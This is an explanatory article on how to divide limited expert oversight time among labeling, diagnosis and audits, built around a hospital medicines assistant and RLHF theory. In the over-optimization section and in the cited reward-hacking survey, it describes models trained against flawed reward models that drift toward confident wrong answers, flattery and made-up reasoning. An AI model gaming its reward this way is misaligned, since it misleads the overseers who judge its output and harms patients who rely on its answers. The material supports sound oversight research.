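# How to Spend Scarce Expert Oversight Time on Labels, Diagnosis and Audits

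## The three uses of an expert's hour

Human oversight of an AI system means that people judge what the system does and use those judgments to correct it. Almost anyone can judge a dinner recipe, but judging a drug dose or a change to security code takes an expert. An overseer is an expert whose judgment of the system developers trust and whose time is limited. She can spend that time on labeling, diagnosis or audits of internals. Labeling means giving short verdicts on outputs. Diagnosis means finding what in the data, reward, training or prompt produces a failure, and testing that finding. In an audit of internals, she reads or changes the model's internal activity as well as studying its outputs.

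A hospital might use an AI assistant to answer questions about medicines. A pharmacist asks whether a patient with diabetes should stay on 1,000 milligrams of metformin twice a day, and mentions an eGFR (the standard measure of kidney function) of 25. The assistant replies, in a confident and neatly formatted paragraph, that this is a usual dose and the patient can continue. This is wrong because the kidneys clear metformin and, according to its label, the drug must not be used below an eGFR of 30. Over the next week, colleagues notice the same kind of mistake with other drugs.

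In one hour, the hospital's senior pharmacist could rate thirty of the assistant's replies at two minutes each, and the developers could train on her ratings. She could instead look for the cause of the mistake. Perhaps the prompt, the standing instructions that developers put in front of every question, includes a line requiring short answers without complications. She would delete that line, ask the same questions again and see whether the mistake goes away. Or she and an engineer could examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They might find a clear trace of the eGFR there, change it, and see no change in the dose. That would suggest that the eGFR reaches the model but doesn't affect its answer. An audit of this kind would probably take more than an hour.

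### How a judgment becomes training

A rating changes nothing until somebody trains on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as a repeating loop. For a language model it runs roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A person judges them, most often by picking the better of two.
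3. Developers fit a reward model to those judgments. A reward model is a second model that predicts the overseer's judgment and expresses it as a score.
4. The main model writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers.

Step 3 usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 95% when A leads by three. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

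Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons not to have people do the scoring in step 4 themselves: it would take far too much human effort, training would stall while waiting for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The reward model avoids these problems, so a modest amount of labeling can have a large effect. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained by this method to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training.

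### Over-optimization

The reward model's score is only an estimate of the overseer's judgment, but training rewards anything that raises that score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example with three possible answers, which in the pharmacy could be a careful answer, a vague answer and a polished wrong one. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, say a confident tone. If the polished wrong answer has this tone in full and the other two lack it, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

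Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller λ means harder training. With λ at 0.1 for moderate training and 0.02 for hard training, the arithmetic gives:

| Training | Careful | Vague | Polished but wrong | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
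| Hard | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces vague answers with careful ones, but hard training ruins the system. The score rises throughout, so developers who watched only the score would see steady progress. This is called over-optimization, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while the overseer's own rating of the outputs falls. The pharmacist could easily have missed the danger, because if she rates thirty answers before training, there is a 55% chance that the polished wrong one isn't among them.

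More labels make the reward model more accurate and so allow harder training. How much more was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that a given number of comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K measures how far training may move the model from its starting behavior, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets limits the improvement. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further training stops helping and risks over-optimization. More comparisons raise that limit, but very slowly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would multiply it by about 1.4.

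They tested the prediction over that range. A model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, and much smaller reward models were trained on its choices. Each small reward model then picked its highest-scoring answer from as many as 8,192, and the large judge rated that answer. In the main test, the √log M curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain log M curve did almost as well (99.0%), so I would not put much weight on the square root.

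The best-supported finding is that returns diminish steeply. The experiment showed this per comparison, using a machine judge and pairs picked without regard to quality. It did not measure human hours.

Training against a flawed reward model does not always cause answer quality to peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so training against it does no harm. The error does harm when it favors some answers over others, as it often does in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists wordiness, flattery and made-up reasoning among the results. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though the gains shrink with each round.

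### Six kinds of feedback on one answer

Picking the better of two answers is only one way to pass on what an expert knows. Here is what the senior pharmacist could do with the metformin answer:

| Feedback | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A verdict on one output | "Fail", or 1 out of 5 |
| Comparison | A choice between outputs | She prefers a second reply, which advises stopping the drug |
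| Correction | An improved version of the output | She keeps the paragraph but changes the advice to "Stop metformin: an eGFR of 25 is below the limit of 30" |
| Demonstration | An example of good behavior produced from scratch | She writes her own reply without looking at the assistant's |
| Critique | Written comment on what is good or bad in this output | "Gives the usual dose and makes no use of the eGFR in the question" |
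| Explanation | A reason, feature or principle that applies beyond this output | "When the kidneys clear a drug, the dose depends on kidney function, so check that first" |

Ratings and comparisons are both labels. The difference between critique and explanation matters because her critique helps repair one answer about metformin, while her explanation also covers digoxin and gentamicin, which the kidneys clear too. Researchers do not use these words consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues, for instance, use "critique" for a plain good-or-bad verdict on one piece of behavior, which is a rating in the table above.

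The six also differ in how much mental effort they take. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note that demonstrations and descriptions generally take more effort than simpler feedback. They still recommend that when a task needs rare expert knowledge, developers collect highly informative feedback and give experts ways to instruct and describe. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a literature review and design framework, which do not show that an expert's hour achieves more this way.

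### Why expert hours run short

Models produce far more than people can read. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the services through which other companies' software uses Alphabet's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments and other small units) a minute in October 2026. That was more than four times the rate a year earlier, and up from about 22 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). At three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, keeping up would take about 100 million people reading without a break. This overstates the job, since the count includes what users send in as well as what models write. But even if only 1% of the total deserved a human look, reading it would take a million people working around the clock.

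Reviewing work also takes less time than doing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare work by AI models with work by human experts, without telling them which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, against 404 minutes for an expert to do the task, by the experts' own estimates. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

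In the same study, expert review used up most of the time that AI saved. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as a person. When Patwardhan and colleagues added the time for an expert to check each result and redo the ones that fell short of the human version, the speed-up dropped to 1.12. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working alone. Better models leave less to redo, but they do not by themselves shorten the check. Even if a model's work always passed, 109 minutes of review per task would keep the speed-up below four.

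The figure is similar in medicine. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an AI system's work on a particular case. That comes to 17.7 minutes per rubric. This time is not straightforward to compare with the time a rating takes, because a rubric, unlike a rating, can be reused when a new version of the system handles the same case.

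All of these experts could judge the work they faced, given time. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Shlegeris (2024) argues that this is the central case. Shlegeris thinks it more useful to picture an AI that takes very many actions, each of which a person would understand after enough study, than one whose actions no human could understand, as discussions of oversight often do. Studying every action that closely would take too much time, so oversight becomes a trade-off between quality and human time, and better techniques give the same quality for less time.

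Somebody therefore has to decide how much time the overseer spends on each action, which determines how subtle a problem she can catch. Suppose the hospital assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and the pharmacist has 40 hours to review them. She can spend 14 seconds on every answer, or spend 12 minutes on each of 200 answers and leave the other 98% unread. In 14 seconds she would catch a reply in the wrong language, but she might well miss the metformin problem.

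Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels than is now usual and spend far more on each. He asks for research on this. He also distinguishes oversight with too little throughput, where the budget doesn't cover enough judgments, from oversight with too much delay, where judgments arrive so late that AI agents sit idle waiting for approval or training continues on outdated verdicts. Hiring a second pharmacist would increase throughput but wouldn't shorten a two-hour review. He concedes that the argument has a limit, since some actions are so subtle that checking one would exceed the whole project's budget. For those, it makes no difference whether the check is called unaffordable or impossible.

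### Dividing the hours

The problem is how to divide a fixed number of overseer hours among labels, diagnosis and audits of internals so that the system improves most, as judged by the overseer. The answer depends largely on whether improvement is measured per item of feedback (sample efficiency) or per hour of the overseer's work (time efficiency). If a demonstration teaches a model five times as much as a rating but takes twenty times as long to write, it yields a quarter of the improvement per hour. Nobody appears to have compared all three uses at equal human time.

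In principle, an hour of diagnosis is worth spending when it improves the system more than the labeling it replaces would. But the pharmacist must spend some hours on labels whatever she decides about the rest, if only to measure the result. Suppose she deletes the line about short answers and the metformin reply comes out right. To find out whether she has fixed the fault or only that one answer, she has to rate a fresh batch of answers about drugs and patients she didn't use in her search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for the same check on any system trained against a reward model, since a high score is not enough without human judgments held back from training. An audit that leads to a fix needs this check too.

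## How to compare uses of the same hour

A critique that improves the assistant as much as ten ratings has ten times the sample efficiency of a rating. If each rating takes the senior pharmacist two minutes, the critique has better time efficiency only if it takes under twenty minutes to write.

The two measures can even put the same methods in a different order. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, taught a program to tell positive words ("healthy") from negative ones ("scary"). They estimated how long each kind of question takes from experiments with crowdworkers, and simulated the answers from existing human ratings of the words. Multiplying their figures gives the total human time needed to reach 75% accuracy:

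| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labeling but saves only 42% of the time, and picking one word is slightly quicker than ranking. The program learned more per question when people picked from ten words than from three, but less per second. Picking is not the best method in general. With the measured response times, ranking ten words at once did better than everything else, and when the researchers assumed different times, the best question was a choice between two words.

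Every claim about rich feedback therefore needs to include how long the feedback takes, which varies a lot. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), giving reasons aloud took about five times as long as giving the verdict. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), marking good and bad passages added only 9% to the time taken to compare two long answers, probably because the annotators had to read both closely anyway.

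### The information limit

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. A yes-or-no judgment conveys at most 1 bit, and a choice among k causes conveys at most log₂ k bits.

If the pharmacist's team has 64 equally likely suspects for the metformin mistake, naming the right one provides log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. Finding it with yes-or-no questions would take at least six perfect answers, each halving the list (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). Five answers are too few because they have only 32 possible combinations.

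Ratings of ordinary outputs fall well short of 1 bit each, because most of them are predictable. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016), which deals with finding errors in collections of logical rules, compares a predictable question to tossing a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. When the chance of a "fail" is q, a rating carries at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

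bits. This comes to 1 bit at q = 50%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.14 at 2%. If 2% of the assistant's replies are wrong, the pharmacist needs at least 43 ratings to match the 6 bits in a named cause, or nearly an hour and a half at two minutes each. In practice she would need far more. As *STRIDE* (2026) points out, answers with completely different errors can receive the same score, which leaves the model no way to tell where or why it went wrong.

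Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much a little more detail can help. In their example, a learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. They calculated how the difficulty of learning grows under four kinds of feedback. The last column fills in ten options and five steps, and ignores constant factors:

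| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

The top two rows differ so much because a pass-or-fail verdict on a random first attempt is much easier to predict than the position of the first wrong step. Such an attempt is right once in 100,000 times, so the verdict provides about 0.0002 bits of information, while the position of the first wrong step provides about 0.5 bits. The result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading. It also counts attempts, not the time a person would need to find the first wrong step.

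### Why bits alone do not settle value

Many of the bits in feedback may be irrelevant to the task. The pharmacist's model reply about metformin contains her greeting and punctuation as well as the dose rule. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes this point about training on demonstrations, which treats every word as equally informative. A set of k pass-or-fail scores contains at most k bits, but all of them concern success at the task.

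Other bits are relevant, but the model could have worked them out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, in four ways. In one example, a command to delete inactive user accounts became a command to delete all of them. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The same feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one, gains of about 9 and 35 percentage points.

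When the complaints came from real users, the gains were 19 and 27 points, but the AI judge that scored these repairs agreed only weakly with human annotators.

Models also fail to use some of the feedback they get. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents this and rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but does not find the cause. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only a little.

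The overseer's mistakes also reduce the information in each answer. A yes-or-no answer from someone who errs at random one time in ten carries at most 0.53 bits, so matching the 6 bits above would take at least 12 such answers. Human comparisons can be noisier than that. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators judging which of two answers was better reached an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

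A person's reliability also affects which kind of feedback is most informative. Kaufmann and colleagues report that demonstrations convey more than comparisons when the person is highly reliable, and that comparisons are the better choice otherwise. Fatigue can make her less reliable, so the best choice might change during an afternoon. It can also change as the system learns. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) reports simulations in which demonstrations were the best feedback at the start, and comparisons became better once the system had a rough estimate of what the person wanted.

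Counting bits is useful for ruling out plans that can't work, such as identifying one of 64 causes from five ratings. To choose between plans that could work, the pharmacist needs to know how many failures each would remove per hour of her time.

### The break-even rule

Take a single failure and a fixed block of the overseer's hours. If she spends the block on diagnosis, she finds the cause with probability p, and the fix then removes a share g of the failures. Otherwise she removes none. On average, she removes p × g. If she spends the same hours on labels, training on them removes a share f. Diagnosis therefore wins when

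p × g > f

Here is an example in which every figure is invented. The pharmacist has 40 hours, enough for 1,200 ratings at two minutes each. The kidney-function mistake appears in 2% of replies, so she will see it in about 24 of the 1,200. Suppose that 200 ratings of replies with the mistake would halve its frequency, and that another 200 would halve it again. Then

f = 1 − 2^(−24/200) ≈ 8%

Suppose also that 40 hours of diagnosis have an even chance of finding the cause (p = 0.5) and that fixing it would remove 90% of the mistakes (g = 0.9). Diagnosis then removes 45% of the mistakes on average, over five times as many as labeling.

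The result depends heavily on how often the mistake appears among the replies she rates:

| Share of rated replies with the mistake | Relevant ratings in 40 hours | Removed by labeling (f) | Removed by diagnosis (p × g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 60 | 19% | 45% |
| 10% | 120 | 34% | 45% |
| 20% | 240 | 56% | 45% |
| 50% | 600 | 87.5% | 45% |

Labeling and diagnosis are equally useful when about 14% of the rated replies show the mistake. If someone can gather failures so that half of the rated replies show it, labeling is clearly better. An engineer might do this by pulling every conversation that mentions a low eGFR. If the pharmacist had to gather the failures herself, she could spend up to 28 of her 40 hours on it before diagnosis became an equally good use of her time.

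Research on choosing which cases to label supports searching for examples first. When a type of case is extremely rare, a labeling budget can run out before the first example turns up. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) notes that searching may take more effort than labeling but is still worthwhile if the cases are rare enough.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) proves that adding search to labeling brings an exponential improvement in some problems. One of its examples applies to the pharmacy. Suppose the assistant goes wrong only when the eGFR is in a narrow, unknown range. Random questions will mostly miss that range. But once the pharmacist has one wrong reply, she can vary the eGFR to locate each edge of the range, halving the uncertainty with each question, so that ten questions reduce it about a thousandfold. By then she also knows a good deal about the cause,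 so gathering failures may raise p as well as f, an effect the table leaves out.

### Testing the assumptions

The halving curve is probably the weakest assumption in the example. No experiment shows that each further batch of 200 relevant ratings removes half of the remaining mistakes, and the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest slower progress. Their curve describes average answer quality, so it doesn't directly predict how often one mistake occurs, but it can still be used to test the comparison. If the share of mistakes removed were proportional to √log M, where M is the number of relevant ratings, and still 50% at 200 ratings, then 24 ratings would remove 39% and 600 would remove 55%. Diagnosis would still be the better use of time in the first case and the worse one in the second, but by much smaller margins.

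The formula assumes that labels are independent, so it counts every relevant rating as new evidence. If the 600 gathered failures were really 60 cases, each worded in ten ways, they might teach the model little more than 60 ratings would. Labeling would then remove about 19%, and diagnosis would be the better use of the hour. The theory often makes the same assumption. For example, Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the answers are independent given the person's goals. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and context may violate this condition.

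Adding many labels does not make up for a lack of curation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the starting set barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated comparisons improved it steadily.

Labels from AI judges are especially likely to contain the same mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their larger model to choose between a repaired answer and an unrepaired one. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the planted error unaided, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback. Collecting more labels from this judge would repeat its errors on the questions where human review is most needed.

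This calculation assumes that the mistakes have a single cause. If two causes each produce half of the mistakes, finding one removes 45% instead of 90%, and p × g drops to 22.5%, still well above 8%. The problem is worse if either cause is enough on its own to produce the mistakes. For example, the prompt may ask for short answers without complications, while the training examples also ignore kidney function. Deleting the line from the prompt would then change nothing, and the pharmacist would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

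Engineers who repair machines have long faced a version of this problem. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, assume that exactly one part is faulty and that the time or money needed to check a part doesn't depend on what the repairer has already done. Under these and a few other conditions, the repairer spends the least time on average by dividing each part's probability of being faulty by the time needed to check it, then checking the parts in that order, highest first. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the prompt is the cause with probability 0.3 and takes 2 hours to check, the training examples 0.5 and 20 hours, and the reward model 0.2 and 10 hours. Under this rule, the engineer starts with the prompt and spends an average of 18 hours checking, compared with 23 when starting with the training examples, the most likely cause.

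This is also a reason not to treat diagnosis as a single 40-hour gamble. If the fix is again 90% effective, two hours spent on the prompt would remove 27% of the mistakes on average, compared with about 0.4% for two hours of ordinary ratings.

Nobody knows p, the chance that a search will succeed, in advance, but a rough guess is often enough. Diagnosis is the better use of the hour whenever p is greater than f/g. That threshold is 9% when the mistake appears in 2% of the rated replies, 38% when it appears in 10%, and 97% when it appears in half. Few people would put their chances below 9% or above 97%, so the guess matters most when the threshold falls between those figures.

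The probabilities should also be updated after each check. If a check rules out the prompt, the probability that the training examples are the cause rises from 0.5 to 0.71. This holds only if the true cause is on the list. Breese and Heckerman cover unlisted faults with a service call that fixes anything for a set price, but developers of language models have no equivalent service.

Even if p is correct, p × g is an average, so it doesn't show the risk. In the example, diagnosis removes either 90% of the mistakes or none. If the hospital will not use the assistant until fewer than 1% of replies contain the mistake, diagnosis has an even chance of meeting that limit, because success would reduce the rate to 0.2%. The 1,200 ordinary ratings would reduce it only to 1.8%. A hospital that only needed some improvement by Friday might reasonably prefer the ratings.

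The pharmacist's fix may remove 90% of the mistakes in the cases she studied but far fewer elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues describe the same problem with scoring rules that experts write by hand, which can work well in the training situations and fail in others. They recommend treating such a rule as evidence of what the expert wants instead of taking it literally. In the example, ordinary labeling would match the fix only if g fell to 16%. Labels may also help less on new cases, so a fair comparison measures both f and g on those cases. It should also subtract any new mistakes that the fix introduces, such as replies too long to read at a busy counter.

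Measuring g takes time as well. If the mistake still appeared in 2% of replies, the pharmacist would have to rate 149 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This would take five hours, which should come out of the 40 she sets aside for diagnosis. With new questions of a kind that used to produce the mistake half the time, five replies would be enough.

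## Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

In the break-even example, the pharmacist labels by rating replies. She could also compare them, correct them or write her own. These methods differ in how much they teach the model and how long they take.

### From choices to scores

Ratings are hard to put on a steady scale. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A pharmacist who has just read five dreadful replies may give a mediocre one 4 out of 5. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because she only has to pick the better reply. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula then turns her choices into scores. If P is the probability that reply A beats reply B, then

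score of A − score of B = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists prefer A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to a third reply, C, in 7 of 10. The score gap between A and B is ln(8/2) = 1.39, and the gap between B and C is ln(7/3) = 0.85. Setting C's score at 0 gives B 0.85 and A 2.23. The formula predicts that A would beat C about 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

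The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave them unchanged. Comparisons therefore show which reply is better, but not whether either is good enough. If both would harm the patient, the pharmacist still has to pick one. A hospital needs pass-or-fail ratings to check that fewer than 1% of replies contain a mistake.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

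Jeon and colleagues extend the same idea to many other kinds of feedback. They treat the person as choosing from a set of options, with better options more likely to be chosen:

P(choosing c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

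Each kind of feedback is a choice from a different set of options. In a comparison, the expert chooses between the two replies on the screen. In a demonstration, she chooses from all the replies she could have written, and in a correction, from all the changes she could have made. If she never errs, the option she chooses is at least as good as every option she passed over, which rules out any scoring rule that ranks one of the others higher.

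Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If the robot doesn't know whether walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal are each good or bad, there are eight possible combinations.

| Feedback | What the person does | What this rules out | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Prefers a route around the rug to one across it | Walking on the rug is good | 4 |
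| Correction | Pushes the robot's path away from the rug | The same, and getting the rug dirty is good | 2 |
| Demonstration | Shows the best route from start to goal | Both of these, and reaching the goal is bad | 1 |

Both routes end at the goal, so comparing them gives no information about it. In general, a choice gives information only about how the options differ. If two replies about metformin both ignore the eGFR, the model cannot learn to use it from the pharmacist's choice between them.

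A demonstration rules out so much because it counts as a choice over every alternative. That is a strong assumption, since a pharmacist who writes a reply in four minutes at a busy counter isn't claiming that no better reply exists. Jeon and colleagues also warn that developers may get the set of alternatives wrong, because nobody lists them.

A correction can be read more cautiously, as showing only that the edited reply is better than the original. This makes it a single comparison, but an unusually clear one, because the two replies differ only in the words the expert changed. Two replies that the assistant wrote separately may differ in length, tone and dose at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference decided her choice.

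CH-Wang and colleagues got many such close pairs with little extra work. Their annotators compared two answers and marked the bad passages, and an AI model rewrote those passages. Each rewrite gave a new pair for training. A plain comparison took 419 seconds and produced one pair. The full procedure took 455 seconds and produced 10.4 pairs on average, or one every 44 seconds. These pairs overlap heavily, so ten of them are probably less useful than ten comparisons of unrelated answers.

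### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how well a system learns from different kinds of feedback. They used ten simulated environments: six in which a body learns to move (by running, hopping or swimming, for example), one with a robot arm and three with a car in traffic. A program generated the feedback from the true reward and from the behavior of expert agents:

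| Kind of feedback | What the program provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two clips, leaving out near-ties |
| Correction | An expert's clip from the same starting point, preferred to the original |
| Demonstration | An expert's clip, preferred to random behavior |
| Description | A score for a whole group of similar situations and actions |
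| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Metz and colleagues collected 10,000 clips or groups for each kind of feedback, trained a reward model on them and then trained a new agent on the reward model's scores. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a jointed body learns to swim. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In Swimmer and in Ant, which has a four-legged body, every kind of feedback produced agents that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

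They also added noise to the rewards the program used to generate feedback. In the two environments they show in detail, reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from it. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. They guess that noise mainly scrambles nearly equal pairs, which pushes the reward model to rely on clear differences.

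The researchers combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the six reward models' scores, and also tried giving more weight to models whose predictions were more certain. The combination matched the best single kind in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single kind in Walker2d, a walking task. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds works better than using all six.

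For an overseer, the most interesting result is that descriptions worked well, because one description covers many cases. The pharmacist might give 1 out of 10 to every reply that recommends the usual dose to a patient with failing kidneys. But the program had advantages she lacks. It calculated each group's score from the true reward, and its 10,000 groups covered the full range of behavior in the data. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. They also held the number of items roughly equal, rather than the time spent, so the ranking concerns sample efficiency.

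Their results also show that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not predict how well the trained system will behave, so developers have to judge the system itself. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models agreed poorly with the true reward. In Ant, agents did badly despite high agreement.

### Unlimited comparisons and five questions

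Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops (in which a person halts the robot partway). They measure ambiguity by the volume of scoring rules that still fit the feedback. Their result concerns what each kind of feedback could teach in principle, whereas simulations show what happened with one amount.

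The proof relies on the fact that a demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons, each showing that the best behavior beats an alternative from the same starting point. A person who can make every comparison therefore provides everything a demonstration does. She can also rank two flawed behaviors, which a demonstration leaves unranked. In the pharmacy example, demonstrating the careful answer shows that it beats both the vague answer and the polished wrong one, but not that the vague answer is better than the wrong one. That ranking matters if the assistant can't yet write the careful answer, because the choice in training is then between the other two.

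The result assumes that the person never errs, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that at least one comparison adds information the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. It also assumes that the person can compare any two behaviors, including ones with different starting points. For a language model, this would mean comparing a reply to one patient about metformin with a reply to another patient about antibiotics.

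Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two answers to the same question. When comparisons are restricted this way, the proof no longer shows that they have an advantage over corrections, because all the extra information came from pairs with different starting points. Comparisons keep their advantage over demonstrations, because the pharmacist can still rank two flawed answers.

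Forty hours of expert time is also far from "unlimited". Sorting 1,000 replies with no other information about them takes about 8,500 comparisons even with the best possible method, or 284 hours at two minutes each.

When Larian and colleagues allowed only five questions of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity. Each comparison adds one inequality, whereas a demonstration adds one for every alternative it beats. Earlier simulations by Jeon and colleagues fit this result, with demonstrations best at the start and comparisons best later. But five demonstrations take much longer than five comparisons. If a demonstration takes twenty minutes and a comparison takes two, five demonstrations should be compared with fifty comparisons. Larian and colleagues count questions and constraints, so their results don't show which kind of feedback is the better use of the same amount of expert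 time. Jeon and colleagues note that a system choosing which kind to request could take into account how much human time each requires.

The choice of cases can matter more than the kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if that environment never tests some relevant feature. The pharmacist could spend a year comparing replies about patients with healthy kidneys without teaching the assistant anything about the eGFR.

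They then tested a method that picks the most informative environments first, then the questions to ask within them. On simple grids, it learned rewards that led to perfect behavior in ten layouts not used in training. Spreading the same number of questions evenly across the training layouts did not lead to perfect behavior in those ten.

In a second test world, which contained lava, randomly chosen comparisons did worse than emergency stops, even though stops are in theory the weakest kind of feedback. The stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. The pharmacist has the same problem if she compares random pairs of replies. If 2% of replies, at random, contain the kidney mistake, only about 4% of pairs contain one reply with the mistake and one without. This is a strong reason to direct her to the hard cases.

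The exact mix of demonstrations and other labels seems to matter less. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines how to split a fixed annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning. Many splits came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range of such splits was wider for larger models. Splits that worked well for a small model also worked well for a large one. These findings held even when the two kinds of annotation had different prices. A team can therefore try a few splits on a small model and use any that works well for the large one, at least if it trains in these two stages.

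### What a label costs in time

People often choose comparisons because they are quick. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison of paintings took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3. At five annotations per painting, 1,000 paintings would need about 38 hours of ratings or 15 hours of comparisons, a saving of 61%. The researchers estimate that ten comparisons per painting, enough for comparable performance, would take 30 hours, which reduces the saving to 21%.

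Comparisons may save no time on simpler judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant difference in time between rating captions and comparing them. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. The researchers suggest that comparisons save more time when a judgment takes more thought.

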